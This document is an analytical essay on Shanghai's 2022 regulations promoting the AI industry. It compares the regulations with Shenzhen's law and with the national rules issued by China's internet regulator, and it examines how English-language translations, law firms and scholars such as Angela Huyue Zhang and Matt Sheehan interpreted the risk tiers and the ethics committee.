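# How English-language analysts read Shanghai's 2022 AI regulations

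## What do the Shanghai regulations say, and how did they reach English readers?

The Shanghai AI regulations are a city law to promote the artificial intelligence industry. The Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, passed them on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October. The city's own English translation is titled *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, 2022). Most of the law's 72 articles concern how the city will help AI companies get computing power, data, money, staff and customers. Seven articles near the end concern the control of AI. They provide for sorting AI products by risk and for an expert ethics committee, and they list things AI developers may not do.

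There is little direct commentary on the regulations in English. The closest comes from the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang; Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Stanford's DigiChina project, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy; and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Much of what they wrote concerns China's national AI rules or later Shanghai policies.

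### Where a city law ranks

A local regulation, in Chinese law, is a law that the people's congress of a province or city passes for its own territory. Shanghai is one of four cities that answer directly to the central government, so its congress legislates at the level of a province. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), such regulations rank below the constitution, below national laws and below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. (The wording comes from a 2023 amendment, but the ranking is older.)

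Under Article 82 of the Legislation Law, a province-level congress can still regulate a subject that no national law covers yet, except for reserved matters such as crimes and basic taxes. Once a national law takes effect, any local provision that contradicts it is void, and the local legislature has to amend or repeal it. China had no national AI statute in September 2022, so Shanghai was fairly free to write its own rules.

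Ministries' rules do not automatically outrank a local regulation. If the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the question goes to the State Council. The State Council can decide in favor of the local regulation on its own authority, but if it favors the ministry's rule, it must refer the question to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress.

That matters because most of China's binding AI rules come from a ministry-level body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The CAC has issued separate rules for different technologies. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that ranks feeds and search results, took effect on 1 March 2022. Its rules on deep synthesis, meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, were still a draft when Shanghai legislated. The final version took effect on 10 January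 2023, according to the editor's note on DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The CAC and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes a further set of rules, for AI companions, with a start date of 15 July 2026.

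### Fifty-one articles of industrial policy

| Chapter | Articles | Number | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–12 | 12 | Definitions, departments' duties, negative list |
| II. Basic elements and innovation | 13–26 | 14 | Computing power, algorithms, data, research |
| III. Development of the sector | 27–45 | 19 | Funding, land, talent, chips, robots, vehicles |
| IV. Enabling AI application | 46–63 | 18 | Procurement, use in business, daily life and city government |
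| V. Governance and security | 64–70 | 7 | Risk tiers, ethics committee, prohibited acts |
| VI. Supplementary provisions | 71–72 | 2 | Technologies covered, start date |

Chapters II to IV, which set out the industrial policy, take up 51 of the 72 articles. The city is to build public computing platforms, ensure that small firms can use them, and hand out extra computing power "as a reward". It is also to publish regularly updated lists of open public data and encourage companies to trade data products on the Shanghai Data Exchange. City and district finance departments are to give special support to a company's first AI chip off the production line or the first version of its software, and to look into subsidised loans. There is to be a government AI fund, and help for firms that want to list on the stock market. Favoured projects can get help with land use, building height and power supply.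 Skilled staff can get help with housing, schools and household registration, the permit that determines access to many city services.

Chapter IV is about finding customers. Government departments and state-owned enterprises "shall take lead" in buying from an official list of demonstration applications, and government purchasers may skip the public tender for innovative products if they get approval. The chapter then covers specific uses, which include factories, banks, hospitals, courts and the management of glass facades on buildings.

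Article 6 gives oversight of the AI sector to the municipal department of economy and informatization, which also plans and promotes the sector. The city's cyberspace office has a narrower job, covering network security and online content.

### The articles on control

Two provisions on control are outside Chapter V. Article 9 encourages any innovative activity in AI that national or city rules do not explicitly prohibit, and directs departments to "explore the formulation of a negative AI list". A negative list names the activities that are barred or need permission and allows everything else. The regulations do not include such a list.

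Article 16 is mostly about creating a market for algorithm models, but it also covers testing. For models that involve the public interest, developers "shall be encouraged to submit evaluation reports" to the city and to explain the algorithm's basic principle and purpose in terms the public can follow. Departments are also to explore a filing system for models that have been tested. None of this is compulsory, whereas the CAC had already required filing within its own field. Under the rules in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider whose service can sway public opinion must file details of its algorithm, including a self-assessment report, within ten working days of offering the service.

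Article 65 sets the risk tiers. High-risk AI products and services are subject to "list management", which means supervision of the products named on an official list, and to a compliance review based on "necessity, legitimacy and controllability". Low- and medium-risk products get "pre-disclosure and post-control", which means the company discloses first and control comes afterwards. The stated aim is to promote trial use. The article does not define high risk, give an example of it, name a reviewer, or specify whether the review comes before launch. The city government is to write the procedures separately, so a company reading the regulations on 1 October 2022 could not have known which tier its product was in.

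Under the same article, the city is to explore sandbox regulation, in which a company tries out a new product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Departments may also draw up a list of minor violations that will bring no administrative penalty. Officials would respond to those with criticism, guidance and face-to-face meetings.

The no-penalty list, which got a good deal of press attention, is less novel than it looks. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) already exempts anyone who commits a minor violation, corrects it promptly and causes no harm. It also lets officials waive the penalty for a first offence that causes slight harm, if the offender corrects it in time. A Shanghai list could add predictability, since companies would know in advance which AI violations count as minor.

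Under Article 66 the city is to set up an expert committee on AI ethics with six duties:

1. to take the lead in drafting ethical guidelines;
2. to guide universities, companies and industry bodies in research on AI ethics, and to promote participation in debates at home and abroad;
3. to encourage AI companies to explore internal systems for ethical safety;
4. to assess the potential risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety;
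5. to advise on ethics, including for government departments;
6. to raise public awareness.

The fourth duty is the closest to oversight, but it only requires the committee to make assessments. The article gives the committee no power to approve products, stop them or fine anyone.

Article 67 uses the firmest language, "shall not". AI developers and users may not provide products that endanger state or public security, or that threaten users' safety, property or privacy. They may not discriminate by ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religious belief, use algorithms for price discrimination, consumer fraud or monopoly, or use deep synthesis for acts "prohibited by the State". The last item covers anything else that breaks the law or offends public order. Much of the article therefore refers to duties that exist elsewhere. The remaining articles of the chapter are narrower and cover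 security inspections of AI applications (64), safeguards for biometric identification (68), a ban on discriminatory conditions when employers use AI in hiring and promotion (69), and alternatives to automated public services for people such as the elderly and the disabled (70).

The regulations have no chapter on penalties, and no article sets a fine for breaking Article 67 or for skipping the compliance review in Article 65. Shanghai could have included penalties, because the penalty law lets local regulations create any administrative penalty except restricting personal freedom and revoking a business licence. Where national law already sets a penalty, local regulations must stay within its limits. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms do have a chapter on legal liability, with fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A company in Shanghai that discriminates against users or leaks their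 data can still be punished, but under another law.

City officials described the regulations in much the same way. In *Industry dynamics of September 2022* (2022), the city's economy and informatization commission (SHEITC) quoted Yan Rui, the legislature's director of legal affairs, as saying that their "basic orientation" was that of a promotion law that works through incentives.

### Two claims to be first

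Shanghai and Shenzhen, the technology hub next to Hong Kong, can both claim China's first AI legislation. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress adopted its *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) on 30 August 2022 and published it on 5 September, effective 1 November. Shanghai passed its regulations three weeks after Shenzhen, but they took effect a month before Shenzhen's.

Shenzhen Daily, in *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022), called Shenzhen's text "China's first special legislation on the industry". Two weeks later the state news agency Xinhua, in *Shanghai rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022), called Shanghai's "China's first provincial-level one in the AI sector". Both are right, because Shenzhen is a city within Guangdong province, while Shanghai has the rank of a province. Coverage sometimes dropped the qualifier "provincial-level".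 The legal digest China Justice Observer, for example, ran the headline *Shanghai Promulgates China's First Local Regulations on AI Industry* (2022), which is wrong because Shenzhen adopted its regulations first.

The two texts also differ in legal standing. Shenzhen's is a special economic zone regulation, which may adapt national law under an authorisation from the National People's Congress and then prevails inside the zone. Shanghai has comparable authority only for one district, Pudong, and its AI regulations are ordinary local regulations that cover the whole city.

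### The routes into English

Xinhua's report of 23 September 2022 was among the first accounts in English. It is short and covers public computing power, the sandbox, the ethics committee and the protection of groups such as the elderly, but it hints at the risk tiers only with the phrase "grading management". On 3 October, China Daily published a fuller feature, *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (Wang, 2022), which singled out the tolerance for minor infractions. In it, Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer, defended this tolerance by arguing that research is a process of making mistakes. His argument reasonably supports leniency in laboratories, but Article 65 covers violations in AI development generally. *Shanghai Rolls out Regulations to Boost AI Development* (Zhong, 2022), a report for Science and Technology Daily, led with open-source sharing and the strategic advisory committee, which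 is separate from the ethics committee. China Justice Observer said the ethics committee would set "the boundary of AI applications", which goes well beyond its six duties.

English readers have had two main versions of the full text, the city's own and *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. They mostly agree, but the differences can mislead. "List management" in the city's version is "checklist-style management" in CSET's, and the negative list is a "negative checklist", which sounds more like a form to fill in than a boundary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so companies are to explore "ethical safety" in one version and "ethics and security governance systems" in the other.

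One difference between the translations changes the meaning. The city's translation refers to a list of minor acts that bring no administrative penalty, while CSET's refers to "a list of non-administrative penalties for minor violations". Someone who read only CSET's version would conclude that Shanghai planned penalties of some other kind. The reports by Wang and China Justice Observer both support the city's reading. However, the city's translation omits the word "center" in several places, producing phrases such as "data infrastructure" where CSET has data center infrastructure.

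CSET also translated the Shenzhen regulations, and its two introductions give quite different impressions. CSET writes that Shanghai's regulations "aim to marshal supercomputing infrastructure, data centers, financing, and talent" and to apply AI in municipal government. The introduction does not mention the risk tiers or the ethics committee. CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) also opens with the promotion of industry, but adds that the rules "stress the importance of ethical guidelines" to prevent discrimination and invasions of privacy.

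The two cities' regulations do differ, but less than their introductions suggest. AGORA, a CSET-connected online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full English text of Shenzhen's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). Shenzhen's ethics committee is to "evaluate and supervise" how companies follow ethical norms. Developers there must carry out ethical reviews and risk assessments, and must explain algorithms used in public decisions, where Shanghai only encourages an explanation. Shenzhen's text also says that violators face liability under national law. But both cities have an ethics committee, risk tiers and a list of prohibited acts, and both texts are overwhelmingly about industry.

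AGORA's entry for Shanghai's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) reproduces CSET's translation under a machine-generated summary marked "Use with caution". The summary mentions ethical practices and stronger governance but leaves out the risk tiers, while the equivalent summary for Shenzhen includes them. The entry also lists 22 September 2022 as the date Shanghai "proposed" the regulations and 1 October as the date of enactment, but the regulations were adopted on the first date and took effect on the second. AGORA's enactment dates place Shanghai before Shenzhen.

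## Do analysts think the risk tiers and ethics rules bind companies?

The fullest scholarly reading in English, Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests that the risk tiers and ethics rules mostly do not bind companies. Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that China's recent AI laws, including local ones, do little to protect the public and a good deal to encourage the industry. Most of the article is about the Interim Measures, the national rules for generative AI, and only a few paragraphs concern Shanghai and Shenzhen.

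### How a law can work without punishing anyone

Legal scholars usually say that people obey the law because they fear punishment or because they accept the authority of whoever made the rule. Zhang takes up another explanation, which the American legal scholar Richard McAdams calls the expressive power of law. A law gives people information, such as what officials will tolerate. It also helps them coordinate, because each person knows that everyone else has seen the same rule. For example, most drivers would keep to the same side of the road even if the police never fined anyone.

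Zhang thinks this matters especially in China, for three reasons. Regulators and judges answer to the leadership above them, so when a law is vague they look for signs of current policy. Passing a law requires agreement among agencies that often disagree, so a law is a more credible sign than a policy announcement. Chinese authorities also tend to begin enforcement campaigns with new rules, which show the whole bureaucracy where to direct its effort.

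Even an omission from a law can signal what the government will tolerate. For two decades, almost all Chinese technology companies raised money abroad through offshore structures of doubtful legality. A 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law proposed stricter controls on these structures, but the final law of 2019 omitted the controls, and many investors concluded that the government would tolerate the structures. Draft rules can also signal a crackdown. In November 2020, regulators published draft rules on online lending, and the fintech company Ant Group had to suspend its record share offering the next day. Draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms followed about a week later. Agencies in fields from banking to education then took harsh action against the big technology companies.

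Zhang's main evidence on AI is how the CAC's rules changed between the draft of April 2023 and the final Interim Measures. The draft would have required companies to ensure that AI-generated content was true and accurate, and given them three months to retrain a model that produced illegal content. The final version dropped the deadline, softened the duty of accuracy and exempted services not open to the public. Zhang reads these changes as a pro-growth signal to investors and to the officials and judges who would apply the rules.

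The article makes no such comparison of drafts for Shanghai. The city also legislated ten months before the Interim Measures, so it cannot have been responding to them. Zhang holds that higher-level laws send stronger signals, which would make a city's regulations a fairly weak signal.

The idea of coordination fits Shanghai better. Zhang looks for provisions that bring together government departments, companies, data, computing power and technical standards, and the Shanghai regulations have articles on all of these. Article 37 creates an "AI Shanghai Standard" logo for standards that outside evaluators rate as advanced.

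### Zhang's verdict on the two cities

Zhang observes that Shanghai and Shenzhen both sort AI by risk but that neither explains how to classify a product. Zhang treats this as a wait-and-see approach. The cities apparently did not want to stifle the industry, and they may also have wanted to avoid rules that could conflict with a future national AI law. The provisions on risk assessment and ethics review also lack specifics, Zhang writes, so in practice they "often seem to function more as superficial formalities".

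The point about classification is clearly right. The motive is harder to establish, because Shanghai could have written the same article either to help companies or because it was waiting for Beijing. Article 65 gives the pro-growth explanation some support, since one of its stated purposes is to "expand the development space of AI".

The claim about formalities is the strongest and has the least evidence. Zhang cites no enforcement records, court cases or interviews for it, and the passage also covers a May 2023 Beijing policy on generative AI. Zhang infers the claim from the text of the rules, reasoning that officials cannot do much with a rule that has no procedures. That reasoning seems fair to me, but it doesn't show what officials or companies did.

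It also fits Shenzhen better than Shanghai where ethics reviews are concerned, because only Shenzhen requires companies to carry them out.

### Shenzhen's wording, applied to Shanghai

Zhang uses the phrase "pre-emptive assessment and risk warning" to describe how both Shanghai and Shenzhen treat high-risk AI. CSET's translation shows that this is Shenzhen's rule, and Shanghai's Article 65 contains neither element.

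| | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Factors for sorting products | None given | Risk level, use and scope of influence, among others |
| High risk | List management, plus a compliance review for necessity, legitimacy and controllability | Assessment in advance and risk warning |
| Low and medium risk | Disclosure in advance, control afterwards | Disclosure in advance, tracking afterwards |
| Detailed procedures | Left to the city government | Left to the city government |
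| Company's duty to assess its own risks | None | Ethics review and risk assessment |

The difference could matter to a company, which could use a list to look up whether the high-risk rule covers its product. A compliance review could presumably end in a refusal, while a risk warning might leave the product on sale. On paper, Shanghai may be stricter with the products it lists, while Shenzhen puts more duties directly on companies. Zhang's broader argument still holds despite the slip, because both cities left the procedures for later.

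Zhang also compares China with the European Union, whose AI Act was close to final adoption at the time. Zhang predicts that the Act will bring substantial obligations before launch, rigorous enforcement, and fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. Zhang is discussing Chinese AI rules in general, but the contrast is even starker with Shanghai's regulations. Both they and the EU Act sort AI by risk, but only the Act lists high-risk uses in an annex and sets fines. Zhang expects China's leniency to give its companies a short-term advantage, at the risk that regulators will react too late if AI causes serious harm.

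In *AI Ethics and Governance in China*, Arcesati (2023) of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, set out to compare the two cities directly with the EU. Arcesati planned to use government documents, Chinese media coverage and local experts' commentaries, and then conduct interviews. The abstract describes research still under way and gives no findings.

### A diagnostic tool under Article 65

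Suppose a Shanghai company has built software that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a doctor to check. The regulations cover this tool because the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress included computer vision among the technologies they apply to. The company has to work out the tool's risk tier, but the regulations do not give it a way to do so.

The ethics committee is supposed to assess the risks of AI in health, which suggests that legislators saw the field as sensitive. But Article 45 promises greater support for diagnostic algorithms, and Article 57 promotes AI in medicine generally.

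If the tool is high-risk, it has to be put on a list, but Article 65 does not specify who does this. It could be the economy and informatization department, which oversees the sector, the market regulator, which supervises product quality, or the health department. The article also does not specify whether the list would name individual products or whole categories, such as diagnostic imaging.

The tool would then face a compliance review. One reviewer might ask whether hospitals need it, whether the company obtained its training scans lawfully, and whether a doctor can overrule it. Another might ask quite different questions, because the regulations do not define necessity, legitimacy or controllability. They also leave open:

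- who conducts the review, and when;
- what evidence the company must provide;
- whether it can sell the tool in the meantime;
- what happens if the tool fails.

If the tool is low- or medium-risk, the company has to disclose something in advance, and control comes afterwards. The article does not specify what the company must disclose, to whom, or what form the control takes.

The company would still need to register its AI medical device and get it approved under a separate system before selling it, and Article 45 only offers companies guidance with that system. Article 65 might add little for this product even if the city had written the procedures.

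The missing procedures matter more for AI that has no product regulator, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Interim Measures do not cover such software if it is not open to the public, and Zhang warns that this exemption leaves a wide range of industrial and in-house AI largely unregulated. Article 69 of the Shanghai regulations prohibits discriminatory conditions in hiring, but it applies to the employer, not the software company.

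Shanghai's ethics committee is advisory and could not stop either product. It could study diagnostic AI and advise the health department, but the department would have to act under its own powers. Shenzhen's committee has a supervisory role, but its listed duties do not include stopping a product either. The city's industry department handles that committee's daily work and is also responsible for developing the AI sector.

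### What lawyers told companies

Lawyers writing for companies took the tiers more seriously. *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023), by Peter Schildkraut, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, and Hazel Zhang, a former associate there, covered both cities. They agreed that it was unclear which products would count as high-risk, but they expected the city governments to fill in the details, probably drawing on the central government's non-binding guidance on AI ethics.

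They also wrote that high-risk products in both cities would apparently need a compliance review before going on the market. This merges the two laws in the opposite way from the 2024 article. "Compliance review" is Shanghai's term, but only Shenzhen's rule explicitly requires high-risk AI to be checked in advance. An advance check is still a reasonable guess for Shanghai, because it would be odd to require advance disclosure for a low-risk product while letting a high-risk one launch unchecked.

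The lawyers advised companies to consider carefully whether their products complied. That is sensible advice even if enforcement is unlikely, because being caught unprepared is usually worse than preparing unnecessarily, so it is weak evidence about what Shanghai's officials were doing. Local press coverage was closer to the pro-growth reading. *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (Wang 2022), a China Daily report published two days after the vote, carried a comment that the legislation "places emphasis on industry innovation".

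### What Shanghai has done since 2022

Searches in Chinese up to December 2026 found no procedures under Article 65 and no list of high-risk products. Searches in Chinese and English found no announcement that Shanghai had formed the ethics committee. Any of these could exist without being public, or under a different name.

Some recent Chinese accounts suggest that the tiers remain unfinished. A Shanghai news video, 看看新闻's *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), presented the 2022 tiers as part of the city's approach to AI governance but named no list. It then described companies' trouble finding a model for compliance and presented a guidance centre at an AI incubator as the remedy. The centre helps companies with matters such as data security and algorithm filing, both of which are duties under national rules.

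In July 2026 the city's Communist Party committee adopted a set of Opinions on AI development and governance. Zhao Caijing, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, discusses them in *以高水平安全治理建设人工智能发展和治理创新高地* (2026), a commentary for the city's propaganda newsletter. Zhao writes that the Opinions call for Shanghai to "establish" tiered supervision in key industries and fields, but also writes of "improving" it, so I think the word "establish" is only weak evidence that the system did not exist yet. Zhao recommends advance assessment and continuous monitoring in high-risk fields, and gives health care as an example. The diagnostic tool would therefore be high-risk under Zhao's recommendation, which is not a rule.

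Shanghai's efforts to carry out the promotional articles are much easier to find. In 2024 the city government issued *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案*, a plan whose stated purposes include implementing the 2022 regulations. Its targets for the end of 2025 included more than 100 exaflops of AI computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), about 50 demonstration uses of open industry datasets, and three to five incubators for large models. Zhang reports that the Shanghai Data Exchange developed training datasets in 2023, and that Shanghai was among at least 17 cities that promised AI start-ups vouchers for computing power.

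Official writing about "governance" can be about promoting AI. In a 2025 report, Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) described faster progress on the "governance system", but the measures it listed were plans to expand AI applications, cloud computing, open-source software, robotics and AI in manufacturing.

Shanghai has other expert bodies on AI that are easy to confuse with the ethics committee, including two that predate the regulations. The city founded an advisory committee on AI industry security in July 2019, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). An AI strategy committee was meeting by February 2022, as the commission reported in *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee*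 (2022). AI ethics guidelines from Shanghai also don't necessarily come from the ethics committee. Tongji University presented one set at the city's annual AI conference, according to SHINE's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023).

### The case against Zhang

The best objection to Zhang's reading is that other laws already bind the same companies. Schildkraut and Zhang point to the national laws on personal information, cybersecurity and data security, which each cover some aspects of AI. The CAC's filing rules also apply, and Shanghai companies evidently follow them. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission (上海市科学技术委员会) counted 137 large models that had completed filing. According to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's (新华每日电讯) *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城”* (2026), 196 generative AI services had registered in the city by 30 June 2026.

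Regulators in Shanghai also punish violations. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) reported that the city's internet regulator had ordered app stores to remove 54 apps in a campaign against the misuse of generative AI, and had penalised three service sites that refused to change their practices.

The internet regulator's removal of apps is consistent with Zhang's 2024 article, which describes a government that is strict about controlling information and lenient about most other things. The campaign also followed a directive from Beijing and had no reported connection with Shanghai's risk tiers, so it is weaker evidence against Zhang than it may seem.

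However, some of the article is out of date. Zhang wrote that nobody had yet used the recent AI laws to hold Chinese AI companies accountable for AI-related infringements. The 2025 penalties make that a poor guide to current enforcement, whichever rules the regulator relied on. Zhang also described China's ethics review system as at an early stage, but ten national agencies have since issued dedicated measures for AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

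I think "formalities" is the wrong word, because a formality is a step that companies go through to little effect. The national licensing of AI models may have been close to that at first, since 11 companies received approval about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. But there is no public sign that companies have gone through any step under Article 65. "Dormant" would be more accurate. The Shanghai government could still bring the article into use at any time by issuing the missing procedures, without going back to the city's legislature.

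## What do Carnegie and DigiChina say about local AI rules?

Neither Carnegie nor DigiChina appears to have written about the Shanghai regulations. Matt Sheehan's two main Carnegie papers on how China makes AI rules never mention Shanghai or Shenzhen, and searches of DigiChina's site found no translation or analysis of the Shanghai text. Both have commented on Chinese local governments in general, but mostly on how they promote AI through subsidies and targets, and hardly at all on their lawmaking.

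Sheehan (2023) deliberately left local regulations, such as those on autonomous vehicles, out of *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. The study covered only national documents whose main purpose is to regulate AI or algorithms, so it also excluded national policies that mainly stimulate the industry. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, narrowed the subject to rules that the CAC drafted for public-facing algorithms and generative AI, and examined the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis in detail.

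Shanghai's law is outside the scope of Sheehan's 2023 list of notable documents because it is local. Its purpose of promoting AI might not have ruled it out, since the list includes the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which is mostly about developing AI but also has a timetable for writing AI rules. Readers therefore can't infer from the omission whether Sheehan thinks Shanghai's rules matter.

### From a news app to a national rule

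Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers:

- events in the real world, such as a new technology or business model;
- the ideology of the Communist Party and the priorities of its leader, Xi Jinping;
- a "world of ideas", where scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about the problem;
- the party and state bureaucracies that write the rules.

Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the general direction, but Sheehan found no sign that Xi had micromanaged the AI rules.

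The rules on recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a popular news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader. In December 2016 the founder of its parent company, ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. The party's newspaper, the People's Daily, soon published a rebuttal, and in September 2017 its website ran three articles attacking recommendation algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. It then had an industry alliance set up a committee to study the technology. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the subjects that needed new rules.

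By then, other people had added their own concerns. A September 2020 magazine article caused a public outcry by describing how delivery apps' algorithms pushed couriers to run red lights. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that this was why they included protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. Companies also had some influence. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it, along with a much broader definition of what the rules would cover.

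Most of the drafting happens behind closed doors, but Sheehan pieced together the usual order:

1. A bureau within the CAC writes a draft with help from outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred of them.
2. The CAC's other bureaus comment, followed by other ministries and agencies.
3. The CAC publishes a draft for public comment.
4. The ministries comment again on a revised version.
5. The CAC issues the final rules, sometimes with other agencies as co-signatories.

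Agencies that co-sign a regulation can add their own provisions. Sheehan thinks the market regulator was probably responsible for a late addition to the recommendation rules, a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices.

Local governments have no role in this process. The closest thing to a local authority in the 2024 paper is the CAC's Beijing branch, which summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017 to lecture them about vulgar content. The branch belongs to a national regulator and was disciplining a company, so this isn't an example of a city writing its own rules.

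New York is the only city whose policy appears as a possible influence. An expert the CAC consulted pointed to New York's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and Sheehan thinks this may have helped inspire China's algorithm registry. A Chinese city's law could presumably enter the "world of ideas" in the same way, but Sheehan doesn't discuss this.

### Does Shanghai's law fit the funnel?

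Sheehan never applies the funnel to a local law, so any answer is an inference. It seems to fit Shanghai's law only in part.

The national rules each responded to a specific problem, such as Toutiao, face-swapping videos or ChatGPT. Article 1 of the Shanghai regulations mentions no such problem. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress wanted "high quality development" and a "world-class cluster" of AI companies, which suggests that its motive was economic. The CAC led the national rules, whereas Shanghai's legislature passed the city's regulations, and the department that promotes the industry there also oversees it.

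Shanghai's rules also differ from the national ones in scope. Sheehan calls the national rules "vertical", because each covers a particular group of applications, and contrasts them with "horizontal" laws such as the EU's AI Act, which try to cover AI as a whole. Shanghai's risk tiers are horizontal in this sense. That probably makes them harder to apply, because officials applying Article 65 would first have to decide which of the city's AI products are dangerous, while a regulator who writes rules for news feeds already knows which companies to call in and what to ask them.

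Sheehan also observes that Chinese regulators often issue rules quickly and then fix them with further rules. Article 65 looks like a rule issued this way, but more than four years later there is no public sign of a further rule fixing it.

A later Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), fits Shanghai better. Singer and Sheehan describe how, after the 2017 national plan, local governments drew up their own AI plans, set up research parks and used subsidies to attract companies and skilled people, each hoping to become a national hub. They see the same pattern in local responses to AI+, Beijing's current campaign to spread AI through the economy. Liaoning province, for example, is aiming for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. They don't discuss Shanghai, but most of the city's 2022 law reads like this kind of local strategy in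 legal form.

Singer and Sheehan label the years from 2020 to late 2022 the "Crackdown Era" and date the turn towards growth from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But Shanghai passed its promotion law two months earlier. The most likely explanation is that their eras describe the central government's attitude, and that cities kept trying to attract AI companies throughout the crackdown.

Their paper also describes local control in Zhejiang province, where officials reportedly screen investors before they can meet the leaders of DeepSeek, the AI company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. The officials have also reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's staff. Singer and Sheehan mention no local AI regulation as the basis for either action. If the reports are right, a local government can have considerable control over an AI company without a provision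 like Article 65, so the text of a local law may be a poor guide to how much control companies face.

### Dismissing the rules or using them as a prop

In the 2023 paper, Sheehan complains that foreign commentators tend to treat China's AI rules in one of two ways. Some analysts dismiss the rules as meaningless because the party can ignore its own laws, while some American policy figures use them as a political prop. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road". Sheehan accepts that both positions have some truth behind them, but thinks they distract people from what the rules require of companies.

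Readers are more likely to dismiss the Shanghai regulations than to use them as a prop. The regulations are too obscure to make a good prop, although someone could cite the risk tiers as proof that China is ahead on regulation. They are easy to dismiss because Article 65 has no procedures and the law sets no penalties. This argument is better than the one Sheehan criticises. It doesn't depend on the party ignoring its own laws, and a reader would reach it by looking at the specific requirements, as Sheehan recommends.

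Still, two examples from Sheehan show that vague or modest provisions can end up mattering. The national protections for delivery workers are vague, yet an engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan, one of the two dominant platforms, reported in its public filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. (Sheehan adds that couriers' working conditions still seem to be gruelling.)

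The algorithm registry is the other example. Formally, companies only had to file information. In 2023 regulators began to accept filings for generative AI only once they were satisfied that the model was safe, so registration worked more like a licence. The Interim Measures had not explicitly changed the filing process.

In both cases, however, a powerful national regulator wanted to act. Seven agencies had also issued guidelines on delivery workers shortly before the CAC published its draft. Article 65, by contrast, doesn't even specify which department is responsible. Even with national backing, many provisions in the CAC's early rules are too vague to enforce, according to Singer and Sheehan. One example is the duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

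Readers can reasonably expect little from Shanghai's risk tiers for now, but the law still matters because the city has visibly acted on the promotional provisions.

### What DigiChina translates

Graham Webster edits DigiChina, which began publishing in 2017. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster is asked why the work matters and notes how often people in Washington claim that "you can't know what China's doing". The project had published more than 80 translations and analyses by the time of the interview.

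DigiChina's AI translations include the 2017 national plan, the rules on recommendation algorithms, and the draft rules on deep synthesis and generative AI, all of which are national documents. Its newsletter archive from January 2023 to May 2025 has no headline about a local AI rule. The site's subject tags include algorithmic governance, semiconductors and the digital yuan, but not local regulation.

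Focusing on the national rules is a sensible use of limited time, since they bind far more companies. But it affects what English readers notice, especially because Carnegie's papers link to DigiChina's translations. Someone who followed both would know the CAC's rules well and might never learn that two large cities had passed AI laws. CSET did make Shanghai's text available to English readers, but without the panel of specialists that DigiChina often assembles to discuss a new document.

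In DigiChina's *Forum* of August 2023, five specialists discussed a scholars' draft of a national AI law. Two mentioned the EU's AI Act, but none mentioned that Shanghai and Shenzhen already had laws with risk tiers. Each contributor wrote only a few paragraphs, so they may well have known about the local laws and left them out.

### DigiChina's contributors in 2026

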